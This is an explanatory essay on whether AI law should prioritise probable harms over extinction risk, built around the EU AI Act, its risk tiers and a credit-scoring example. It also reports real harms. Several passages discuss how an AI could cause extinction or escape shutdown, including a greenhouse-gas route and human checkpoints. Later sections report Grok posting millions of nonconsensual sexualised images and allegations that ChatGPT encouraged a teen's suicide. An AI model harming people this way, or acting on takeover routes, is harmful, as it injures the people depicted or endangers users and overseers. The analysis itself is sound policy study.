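# Should AI law target likely harms or existential risk? The EU AI Act and the expected-harm argument

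## What does the argument for regulating likely harms say?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, proposed it in 2021. In the spring of 2023, while the European Parliament was still settling its own draft, several hundred AI researchers and executives warned publicly that AI might one day cause human extinction. Their warning raised the question of which dangers an AI law should address first. Some people wanted lawmakers to focus on harms already happening or likely to happen soon, such as a biased program rejecting a mortgage application. Others thought the chance of extinction, even if small or hard to estimate, deserved at least as much effort.

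Nello Cristianini, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Bath, argued in June 2023 that regulators should start with the likely harms. If the size of a risk depends on how probable a harm is as well as how bad it would be, then a serious and likely harm can be a bigger risk than a terrible but very unlikely one, and regulators should begin with the bigger risk. He added that the people warning of extinction had not said what to do about it.

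### Two warnings and a vote

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing the next generation of AI systems. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it (Fortune, 2023). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did not sign it and complained that it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

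Altman did sign the next warning, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which came out on 30 May. In a single sentence of 22 words, its signatories declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, two of OpenAI's main rivals. No leader of Meta had signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

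The Center, a non-profit in San Francisco, kept the statement short on purpose. It explained in a preamble that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to open up discussion and show how many experts took those risks seriously. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, said that governments and companies should address AI's immediate and future harms together. He compared the situation with the years before COVID-19, when few people thought about pandemics.

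An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, the extreme case, or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm that may fall far short of extinction. Writers set the lower limit in different places, so an estimate of "catastrophic" risk means little without the author's threshold.

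On 14 June, two weeks after the statement, the European Parliament adopted its draft of the AI Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The draft was Parliament's position for negotiating the final law with the Commission and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states. The official summary of the vote, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, is a long list of specific practices, and nothing in it concerns extinction. Members wanted to ban social scoring, predictive policing based on profiling, and software that claims to read emotions in workplaces and schools. They also wanted strict duties for systems that help decide who can get health insurance or that sort emergency calls.

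The draft regulated general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many different tasks, as well as particular uses of AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act* press release on a committee vote in May had already announced special rules for these models. In the June text, those rules dealt with matters such as labelling AI-generated content, preventing illegal content and publishing summaries of copyrighted training data.

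### Cristianini's article

Cristianini's piece appeared that week in The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. Most of it explains the draft. He liked that the draft tied each risk to a particular use of AI and set heavier duties for the more dangerous uses. He gives the example of a bank, which may let software decide who gets a mortgage if someone carefully checks the software for discrimination by sex or ethnic background. The draft had become more explicit about such dangers during its years in the EU institutions, and he approved, because "we need to be specific if we want to get things done."

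He then called the extinction risk in the petitions "generic and very long-term" and objected that the petitioners gave no detail about what to look out for or how to protect against it now. Only two sentences deal with probability. If risk means the "expected harm" that may come from something, he wrote, people would do well to focus on scenarios that are "both harmful and probable, because these carry the highest risk". A very improbable event, such as an asteroid collision, should not take priority over a more probable one, such as the effects of pollution. He thought the draft had "less flash but more substance" than some of the recent warnings.

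Cristianini still ended by praising institutions that try to think about a technology before something goes wrong, an approach he considered better than how people had adopted fossil fuels. He also admitted that nobody knew what AI, or the world, would look like in 2027, when the law might only just have taken effect.

Cristianini had made the complaint about vagueness at more length two weeks earlier, in *How Could AI Drive Humanity Extinct?* He went through the eight categories of risk on the Center for AI Safety's website and could connect only one, the use of AI for weapons, with extinction. Even there the main worry seemed to be chemical weapons, which are already illegal. He also recalled that when Altman appeared before the US Senate on 16 May, he had to be asked twice for a worst-case scenario before he answered that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world". In the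 Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, a set of comments for journalists, Cristianini granted that he could think up some abstract scenarios himself, but he thought that was the job of the people who had written the statement.

This description is accurate for the May statement, which contains no scenario and no proposal. It is less fair to the March letter, whose signatories asked for something definite. It is also odd to compare the May statement, a single sentence, with a bill that had been through years of drafting. The Center wrote that sentence to start a discussion, and nobody offered it as a substitute for legislation.

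Not all politicians in Brussels saw likely harms and existential risk as rival concerns. Brando Benifei, one of the two members who steered the draft through Parliament, came close to Cristianini's view. In an interview in *EU’s new A.I. regulation looks past ‘existential risks’* (Vanham and Gordon, 2023), he accepted that existential risks "are there" but said that the law concentrated on everyday life and "not apocalyptic scenarios". In a speech to Parliament in September, however, Commission president von der Leyen (2023) both promoted the AI Act and read the whole extinction sentence aloud.

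### The argument step by step

Cristianini was writing a short piece and left some steps out. With those steps put back, the argument has five premises:

1. Risk is expected harm.
2. Regulators should deal first with the dangers that carry the greatest expected harm.
3. Those are the dangers that are both serious and probable.
4. Human extinction caused by AI is very improbable.
5. A useful law names the dangers and the remedies. The draft AI Act does this, and the extinction warnings do not.

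Premises 1 to 4 support the claim that preventing everyday harms should take priority over preventing extinction. Premise 5 supports the claim that the draft Act, unlike the warnings, gave regulators something to do.

Expected harm, the term in premise 1, is the probability $p_i$ of each possible outcome $i$ multiplied by its severity $s_i$, summed over all outcomes, or $\sum_i p_i s_i$. In an invented example, a faulty hiring program has a one in ten chance of costing applicants €1 million in lost wages and a separate one in a thousand chance of costing them €50 million. The first possibility contributes €100,000 and the second €50,000, so the expected harm is €150,000.

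People also use "risk" in other ways. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson 2004) lists five common technical meanings, including the unwanted event itself, its cause, its probability, and its "statistical expectation value", which is expected harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, probability is the oldest of the quantitative meanings. So premise 1 is a choice of definition, and it isn't clear that the signatories of the May statement made the same choice. Their phrase "the risk of extinction" makes sense if it refers to an event that may or may not happen, without multiplying its probability by its harm.

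Premise 2 ranks dangers by priority, and a regulator who follows it could still put some effort into those ranked lower. Premise 3 allows more than it appears to, since high enough severity can make up for a small probability.

The argument depends heavily on premise 4, which Cristianini never states. He calls the extinction risk "presumed" and "very long-term" and then mentions the asteroid, which leaves the reader to infer that extinction from AI is about as unlikely, but he gives no figure. Some of the other experts who commented for the Science Media Centre were blunter. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, said that there was no existential threat from AI and no evidence for one. Martyn Thomas of Gresham College argued instead that it is prudent to treat superintelligent systems as a threat unless someone can prove that they would be unable to find a way to eliminate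 humanity. Much of this disagreement is about whether the burden of proof falls on those who warn of the risk, as Cristianini held, or on those who would dismiss it, as Thomas held. If nobody has described how AI could cause extinction, that is some reason for doubt, but it does not by itself make the probability low, because people can fail to describe a route that exists.

The claims about priority and substance are independent. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten will reject premise 4 but may still accept premise 5, and conclude that the people issuing warnings should start drafting rules. Or suppose somebody wrote an excellent bill, with tests, thresholds and penalties, against loss of control, which means people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI model. The complaint about vagueness would not apply to that bill, but premises 1 to 4 would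 still imply that it should come after the rules on mortgages and hiring. Cristianini made the two claims separately. His May article is about specificity and contains no estimate of probability, and he didn't make the expected-harm argument until June.

### Other reasons for the same order

Other writers reached much the same conclusion by different routes, and some of them do not need premise 4. The fullest defence of that premise is *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine Noema by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, all AI researchers at Google and universities in Montreal. It starts from the ways one species has driven another extinct: by competing for resources, by hunting, or by altering the climate or habitat. The essay argues that current AI can do none of these. People supply its electricity, chips and cables, so an AI that killed everyone would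 be destroying its own support. That would change only if mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories all ran without human labour, and reaching such an economy would take a long time, with many "checkpoints" at which people could see the danger and step in. An AI with weapons of mass destruction could kill great numbers of people, but governments would first have to build such weapons and hand over control.

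Richards and colleagues consider whether the AI could talk people into doing the building for it. They answer that the best defence is to work on the scams and manipulation that exist now.

Richards and colleagues make extinction look difficult, but their argument is less persuasive as a reason to wait, because a checkpoint helps only if people recognise it and are willing to stop there. A later analysis in Scientific American also found that extinction would be difficult. None of its extinction scenarios could happen by accident, and an AI would have to overcome major constraints. But it did find a physically possible route, which was to manufacture a few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic that people produce each year. Physical limits on extinction also do little to rule out catastrophe. Richards and colleagues accept that AI systems could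 accidentally contribute to millions of deaths, and think a flawed system is more likely to do so than a superintelligent one. They would let research on extinction continue, and object only to making it a global priority.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) rest their version of the argument on urgency rather than probability. Their article, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, appeared on the website of the AI research group fast.ai on the same day as the extinction statement. They accept that recent progress may have made it more probable that some future system will wipe out humanity, but they argue that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. If the signatories believe existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, then in their view the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once. If the signatories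 believe the danger depends on some unpredictable scientific advance, then inequality and the loss of individual freedom, which people can reduce today, should come first.

The dilemma leaves out the possibility, which Hendrycks had raised in the press release, that a danger may be some way off and still take years to prepare for. Lazar and colleagues partly accept this. They endorse the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not by itself justify inaction against serious harm, and they want institutions that can handle both new and existing risks.

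Another of their arguments is harder to answer. They write that whatever damage people fear from a rogue AI is far more likely to come, and to come much earlier, from a "rogue human" with AI's help. This is plausible, but it doesn't support a law concerned only with everyday decisions such as mortgages. If a person using AI could soon do what others fear from an AI acting alone, catastrophic misuse should be among a regulator's top priorities, and such a law would miss it.

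*Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a July commentary from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argues that policymakers and researchers have limited resources and should devote most of them to the more urgent harms, though they must eventually face existential risk. It justifies the delay with a forecast that AI with general, human-level intelligence is remote. In support, it cites a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce such AI. It also asserts that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician.

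That last claim no longer holds, because by the end of 2026 AI was doing a growing share of the research at the leading laboratories. Brookings had also conceded that building generally intelligent systems would be extremely risky until researchers made progress on getting such systems to do what their developers intend. Its advice to put urgent harms first therefore depended on there being "plenty of time", so someone who accepts the rest of the argument but expects such systems soon should give existential risk higher priority.

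## How does the EU AI Act turn risk into legal duties?

The draft that Cristianini praised became Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most regulators worldwide had settled for ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations on AI, as Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, but the EU wrote binding rules. These rules still mostly regulate AI use by use, the approach Cristianini liked, though general-purpose models have separate rules.

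Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Expected harm is the product of the same two quantities, but the definition doesn't specify how to combine them. The Act also has no common scale for comparing the severity of different harms, such as a wrongly refused mortgage and a broken leg. Lawmakers grouped uses of AI in advance by how dangerous they thought they were, so a company finds its duties by looking up its product's group rather than by calculating expected harm.

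### The four tiers

The European Commission must review the lists of banned and high-risk uses every year. The first review, its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), names four tiers: unacceptable risk, high risk, transparency risk, and minimal to no risk.

Practices in the top tier are illegal however carefully a company manages them. Article 5 of the 2024 text listed eight, among them social scoring, scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases, and inferring people's emotions at work or in school. It also covers AI that manipulates people or exploits their age, disability or poverty, but only where this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Most of the other bans have no such threshold. The Commission justifies them on the grounds that the practices conflict with EU values such as dignity and equality,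 which does not depend on how often they lead to harm. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law nicknamed the "Digital Omnibus on AI", added bans on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two ways an AI system can enter the high-risk tier. The first is through a product. Annex I lists EU safety laws for products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a component that keeps one safe, and the product law requires an outside body to check the product before sale. The second is through the system's use, for which Annex III names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential public and private services, law enforcement, migration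 and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes.

Only the specific uses listed within these areas count as high-risk. In employment, for example, the list includes software that ranks job applicants but not software that books their interview rooms. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list is exhaustive, and the Commission can change it only through a formal procedure.

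The third tier consists of duties to inform, mostly in Article 50. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. Companies whose systems generate images, sound, video or text must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial, and organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. These duties can apply in addition to the high-risk ones, for instance when an employer uses a chatbot to interview applicants.

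All other systems, such as spam filters and most video games, are in the bottom tier. The Act requires almost nothing for these systems beyond some staff training, though other laws on data protection, consumer rights and discrimination still apply.

### What changed after June 2023

In June 2023, Parliament voted for a draft that would have banned predictive policing based on profiling, location or past criminal behaviour. The final Article 5 is narrower and forbids using AI to predict, based solely on a profile or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime. The police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime, and the ban does not cover software that predicts where crimes will happen. Many systems that estimate whether a given person will offend are therefore legal but classified as high-risk.

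The ban on emotion recognition is also narrower than Parliament wanted. It covers only workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes, while Parliament wanted it to cover police and border guards too. Elsewhere, emotion recognition systems are classed as high-risk. Some respondents to a 2025 consultation asked for a ban in migration as well. The Commission saw no immediate need for one, because it had no evidence that the duties for high-risk systems would fail to protect people's rights. Those duties were not yet in force, so there could hardly be any such evidence.

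Parliament had also voted to ban live facial recognition in public places altogether. The final law lets the police use it, with authorisation, for purposes such as finding abduction victims, stopping a terrorist attack or locating suspects in certain serious crimes.

The final law also changed what a company must do if it believes its system is harmless even though the system is on the Annex III list. Parliament's draft would have required the company to notify the national authority, which would then have had three months to object. The final law instead requires the company to write down its reasons, register the system, and show the authority those reasons if asked.

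### One credit-scoring system

Suppose a software company sells a program that uses an applicant's income, debts and repayment history to predict how likely they are to repay a mortgage. A bank uses the prediction to decide whom to lend to. Under the Act, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

The company first has to make sure that its product is legal, because the Act bans social scoring and a credit score also rates people. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's guidelines on banned practices exclude ordinary credit scoring from the ban if lenders use relevant financial data and do not treat people in an unjustified or disproportionate way. A company that also used applicants' friendships on social media would have a much weaker case that its product is legal.

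The next step is to classify the mortgage program. Annex III lists four high-risk uses under essential services, which the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* summarises. One is evaluating the creditworthiness of "natural persons" (people, not companies) or setting their credit score, which is what the mortgage program does. The European Commission's draft guidelines add that human involvement does not change the classification, so the program is high-risk even if a loan officer reviews every recommendation. Splitting the program into modules would not avoid the classification either, because the Commission would assess them in combination.

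The category's boundaries are less intuitive. It excludes programs that score only companies and those that score small-business owners from business data alone. Even when an owner personally backs a company loan, the Commission would exclude the check on the owner's creditworthiness because it considers the company the main beneficiary. That owner may have as much to lose as someone applying for a mortgage. Another law firm, William Fry, notes that the category also excludes programs whose main purpose is to detect fraud.

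Article 6(3) exempts a system from the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and fits one of four descriptions. It may carry out a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work that a person has already completed, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or prepare for an assessment that somebody else makes. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects such as someone's economic situation, and credit scoring clearly fits that definition. The company therefore cannot leave the high-risk tier, even if it has excellent evidence that its program does no harm.

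Article 9 then requires the company to manage risks for as long as the program is in use. The company must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for the intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must revise the analysis when data from actual use come in. It should remove risks by changing the design where it can, and must control those it cannot remove. The remaining risk must be "acceptable".

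Suppose the company tests the program on past customers who repaid their loans and finds that it would have refused 8% of the women and 5% of the men. The company must address this gap because it threatens the right to non-discrimination. At this stage the company comes closest to calculating an expected harm, but the law prescribes a procedure and no acceptable level of harm. The company must choose its metrics and thresholds before testing, and Article 9 doesn't specify whether a gap of three percentage points, or of half a point, is acceptable.

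Article 10 requires the data for training and testing the program to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and the company has to look for biases in them. Checking for ethnic bias requires knowing who belongs to which ethnic group, but EU law restricts the use of data on ethnicity. The Act makes an exception if no other data would do, the company does not pass the data on, and it deletes them once it has corrected the bias. The Omnibus extended this exception to deployers, so the bank can now run its own check.

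The company also has to write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, and design the program so that people can oversee it. A loan officer must be able to understand the program's limits, interpret a score and disregard it, and should know how easily people trust a machine too much. The bank has to choose officers with the training and authority to do this. This arrangement is close to the one in Cristianini's mortgage example.

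Before using the program, the bank must itself assess how it is likely to affect fundamental rights. Article 27 requires this assessment of lenders, life and health insurers, and public services, but not of most private companies. The assessment covers which groups the program will affect, how it could harm them and what the bank will do if those harms occur. The bank must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system, and applicants it refuses can demand an explanation of the program's role in the decision.

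A company that sells a credit-scoring program checks its own compliance before the sale, without an independent inspector. It signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark that also appears on toys, and enters the program in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council confirm in the Omnibus that, among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently require an outside assessor. After the sale, national authorities can demand documents, investigate and order the company to withdraw the program.

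If the company or the bank breaks these rules, the fine can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million risks at most €300,000. Selling a banned social-scoring system carries a higher maximum of €35 million or 7% of turnover.

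### A start date in December 2027

None of the high-risk duties in this example applied in December 2026. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, which entered into force six days earlier, postponed them.

| Rules | Start date in the 2024 text | Start date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged; 2 December 2026 for the two new bans |
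| Transparency duties (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but providers of older generative systems had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament and Council explain the delay in the Omnibus's recitals, the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that give the reasons for it. The technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late, as were official guidance and the national authorities. Parliament and Council concluded that keeping the original date could have raised costs by more than they could justify. The late guidance included the European Commission's guidelines on high-risk classification. Article 6 had required them by 2 February 2026, and the Commission published a draft on 19 May.

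The delay does not mean that anyone had found credit scoring less dangerous. The legislators maintain that they are not reducing the level of protection. That may be true of the duties themselves, but mortgage applicants will get their protection sixteen months later. Some will wait much longer, because systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. A bank could install a credit-scoring program in November 2027 and use it for years without following any of the high-risk rules, and its vendor could keep selling the same version. High-risk systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

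The delay also qualifies what Cristianini admired about the draft. The Act is specific about which uses are dangerous but much less so about remedies, because words such as "acceptable" and "appropriate" leave the hard decisions to whoever writes the technical standards. The separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

### Did anyone measure the harm?

The Act's definition of risk fits Cristianini's argument, but Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues, roughly, that lawmakers drew up the tiers on other grounds. Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu in Estonia, supports risk-based regulation but thinks important parts of the Act are not risk-based. The European branch of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade association of technology companies, supported the longer version of his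 study. Its members have an interest in lighter rules, so his claims need checking. Several of his claims agree with the text of the Act and the Commission's own documents.

Ebers's complaint about evidence is the most relevant to the expected-harm argument. When the Commission proposed the law in 2021, it admitted that good data on harm from AI were scarce. It relied heavily on public consultations that used closed questions and suggested answers, and in places it departed from what most respondents wanted. Parliament and the Council then added banned and high-risk uses with little or no justification. Ebers concludes that the tiers are a political compromise and largely arbitrary.

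"Arbitrary" seems too strong a word for the Annex III list, since many of the uses on it involve an organisation with power over people deciding about their job, loan, benefits or liberty. Lawmakers can have good reasons to worry about such decisions without statistics. But those reasons are not a ranking by expected harm, and there is no sign that anyone made one.

The Commission has since looked for evidence by sorting 3,791 incidents for its 2026 review. The incidents, from January 2024 to May 2025, came from a database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The database collects reports of harm from AI, mainly from the media. Almost half of the incidents fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. About 30% deserved a closer look, and a third of those, or about one in ten overall, probably belonged to the areas in Annex III.

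A substantial portion of that last group matched uses already on the list. In some cases, an algorithm had flagged people on housing benefit for fraud and set off unnecessary investigations. These matches modestly support the list by showing that at least some of the harms lawmakers had in mind do occur, but they are little evidence of how likely those harms are. Estimating how likely a credit-scoring program is to harm an applicant, for instance, requires knowing how many applicants such programs score, and news reports don't provide that figure. The European Commission found the summaries too brief even for precise percentages, and it proposed no change to Annex III.

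When the Commission wants to change the list, it has to consider eleven criteria, which are given in full on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* page. Several would belong in any estimate of expected harm, such as how widely people use the system, whether it has already caused harm, how intense the harm could be and how many people it could affect. Others go beyond expected harm, such as whether people can opt out of the system's decision and whether they are much weaker than the organisation that uses it. Two systems with the same expected harm could therefore rank differently if only one of them affects people who cannot opt out.

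These criteria only partly address Ebers's objection, because they govern changes to the list and nobody has explained how they produced the original one. This also affects later decisions, because the Commission may add a use only if its risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed, and nobody has measured the risk of those uses. In practice, the Commission compares severity by judgment. For example, it decided that AI cameras that catch traffic offenders pose less risk than the listed policing uses, mainly because a traffic offence has milder consequences than a criminal one. The comparison is sensible, and the Commission made it without using probabilities.

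Ebers also objects to having a fixed list at all, because it covers trivial tools, such as software that finds duplicates in a dataset, if they serve a listed use, yet omits autonomous weapons. The weapons example is weaker than it looks, because the exclusion of military AI reflects the limits of EU powers, since member states keep control of their own defence. Chatbots that offer mental health support are a better example of a gap in the list. One government and several respondents raised them in the review, and the Commission agreed that they needed close monitoring, but most of them match no listed use. If they also fall outside the eight areas, the Commission cannot add them itself and would have to propose new legislation.

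The exemption in Article 6(3) addresses the complaint about trivial tools fairly well. The duplicate finder could be exempt as performing a narrow procedural task, provided that it doesn't profile anyone. Ebers objects that the company still has to show that its system qualifies. That burden is not very heavy, since the company makes the first assessment itself and the Omnibus simplified the registration. The exemption does less to bring the tiers closer to measured harm, because its four conditions describe what a system does, not how often it goes wrong.

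Ebers also criticizes the Act for giving too little weight to benefits. Suppose the mortgage program refuses fewer creditworthy women than the bank's loan officers used to. Using it would then reduce discrimination, but the company would have the same duties as if discrimination had increased. Ebers's own example comes from medicine, where an opaque system may diagnose more accurately than one whose reasoning doctors can follow. EU law on medical devices lets benefits outweigh risks, and he finds it unclear whether the AI Act does. The criteria for amending Annex III include the size and likelihood of benefits, but he wants regulators to weigh benefits separately against the risks.

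This is a fair criticism of the Act as a tool for balancing costs and benefits. It is a weaker criticism of the high-risk tier, because high-risk systems are legal and the bank may still buy the better program. The criticism also applies to Cristianini's argument, since a regulator who ranks dangers by expected harm leaves out benefits too.

Better data would not remove Ebers's objection about rights. In his view, a practice either violates a fundamental right or does not, whereas risk comes in degrees and usually describes a whole population. If the program refuses one applicant because of her ethnic origin, the bank has wronged her, even if the average applicant is better off than before. A company that judges the remaining risk of discrimination "acceptable" under Article 9 seems to tolerate some such wrongs.

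However, the Act does not replace anti-discrimination law, and the applicant could still take the bank to court. Authorities also have limited staff and must decide which violations to look for first. They can rank violations by probability and severity without treating the ones they reach later as acceptable. Ebers's objection is therefore compatible with using expected harm to set priorities, as Cristianini did. It counts against using expected harm to decide whether a particular person was treated lawfully.

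Ebers thinks the Act can be fixed. Many of its duties already allow for some proportionality. For instance, human oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The Commission can also issue guidelines that make simple, predictable software easier to approve.

In 2024, Claudio Novelli and four co-authors made a more ambitious proposal to assess each system in realistic scenarios. Their method borrows from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. The assessor considers the hazard, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable those people are, what anyone can do in response, and how these factors affect one another. For the mortgage program, the hazard would be a biased score. Exposure would depend on the number of applicants, vulnerability on whether they could borrow elsewhere, and response on how easily they could get a refusal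 overturned. The assessor would then use a proportionality test to weigh conflicting values, such as equal treatment and wider access to credit.

On this method, a dominant lender's main scoring program could count as a greater risk than the same program at a small bank with many competitors. The method is closer to expected harm than a fixed list is, and it responds to Ebers's complaint that the Act classifies typical cases and ignores actual ones. If authorities used it to decide which systems are high-risk, companies would find it harder to predict their duties, which they need to know before they build a product. The method would also need figures on how often credit scores go wrong and whom they hurt, which incident reports of the kind the Commission sorted do not provide.

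## What harm is AI already doing, and how well is it measured?

Cristianini wanted regulators to start with harms that are serious and probable. AI has already done serious harm to many people, and in several cases regulators, courts or journalists have established how it happened. It is much harder to find out how often these harms occur, or how much of the damage would have happened without AI.

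### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. For more than ten years, until 2019, its tax authority wrongly treated thousands of these parents as fraudsters. Officials could demand back a whole year's allowance over a missing signature, and many families owed tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. An early estimate put the number of victims at about 26,000 parents. By 2025 the authorities had recognised more than 40,000.

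The tax authority used AI to choose which applications to check. From 2013 a self-learning model scored applications for risk, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores without being told why they scored high. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory and illegal, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

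The penalties, however, came from how officials read the law, not from the model. Officials had read it as requiring parents to repay everything after a small mistake, and the highest administrative court upheld that reading until 2019. Staff also started some investigations themselves, for instance into all the customers of one childminding agency. So the 40,000 are victims of a policy that AI helped to carry out, and there seems to be no reliable count of how many were first investigated because the model gave them a high score.

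Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used no AI but wrongly demanded money from more than 400,000 welfare recipients. Its software took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year, so someone who had worked for only six months seemed to have hidden earnings while on benefits. The AI Act does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, so it would probably not apply to a similar scheme today.

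### Arrests after facial-recognition matches

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Facial-recognition software had returned his old driving licence photo as a possible match for a blurry image from the shop's security video. The police had then put his picture in a photo line-up, and a security contractor who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft in person had picked him out. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody, and prosecutors later dropped the case. In 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based on a match alone.

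The software had found faces that looked similar, roughly as its makers designed it to. The danger came when the police put a lookalike in a line-up, because a witness may well choose him.

By January 2025 The Washington Post had identified at least eight people in the United States, most of them Black, who were wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition match. It also found that 15 of the 23 police departments it examined with detailed records had arrested people after a match without independent evidence. The true number of wrongful arrests could be much higher. These cases came to light because the charges collapsed and somebody learned that the police had used the software, which officers often do not disclose. An innocent person who pleaded guilty to get a shorter sentence might never learn that the software was used.

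Data on the software itself is better. In 2019 the US standards agency, NIST, tested many facial-recognition algorithms and found that false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and Black faces than for white ones. But estimating the rate of wrongful arrests from laboratory error rates would also require knowing how many searches the police run, how good their photos are and what else they check before an arrest.

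### Lawsuits over chatbots

The Dutch case rests on official findings, but the evidence that chatbots have contributed to suicides comes largely from lawsuits, and a complaint shows only what one side alleges. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI over his death, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Several US states brought their own suits over chatbots in 2026. Chat logs can establish what a chatbot wrote, but it is much harder to determine whether its replies caused a death.

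OpenAI has published a figure as a share of all users, which most other cases lack. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. This measures how many people in distress talk to ChatGPT, and some of them may be better off for it. To estimate the harm, researchers would have to compare them with similar people who did not use a chatbot.

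### Sexualised images from Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network X. In late December 2025, X users began asking it to alter real photos of women and children by removing their clothes, putting them in bikinis or posing them sexually. Grok posted the results publicly. It posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) in The New York Times. The newspaper conservatively estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

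The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, made a separate estimate from a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok generated between 29 December and 9 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the group, with the help of AI, classed 12,995 of the sample as sexualised images of men, women or children. That is 65%, or about 3 million images if the sample is representative. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports an estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children, which implies that the sample contained only about 100.

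Chance alone could not have distorted these estimates much. With a random sample of this size, the margin of error is under one percentage point for the 65% and about a fifth of the figure for children. The bigger uncertainties are what counts as "sexualised" and how reliably an AI can recognise it. *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that the Center also did not assess whether the people in the images had consented. Some users may have edited photos of themselves. Neither estimate shows how many different people were in the images, since users could have made hundreds of images of one woman.

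X restricted the feature on 14 January, although Engadget noted that the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people.

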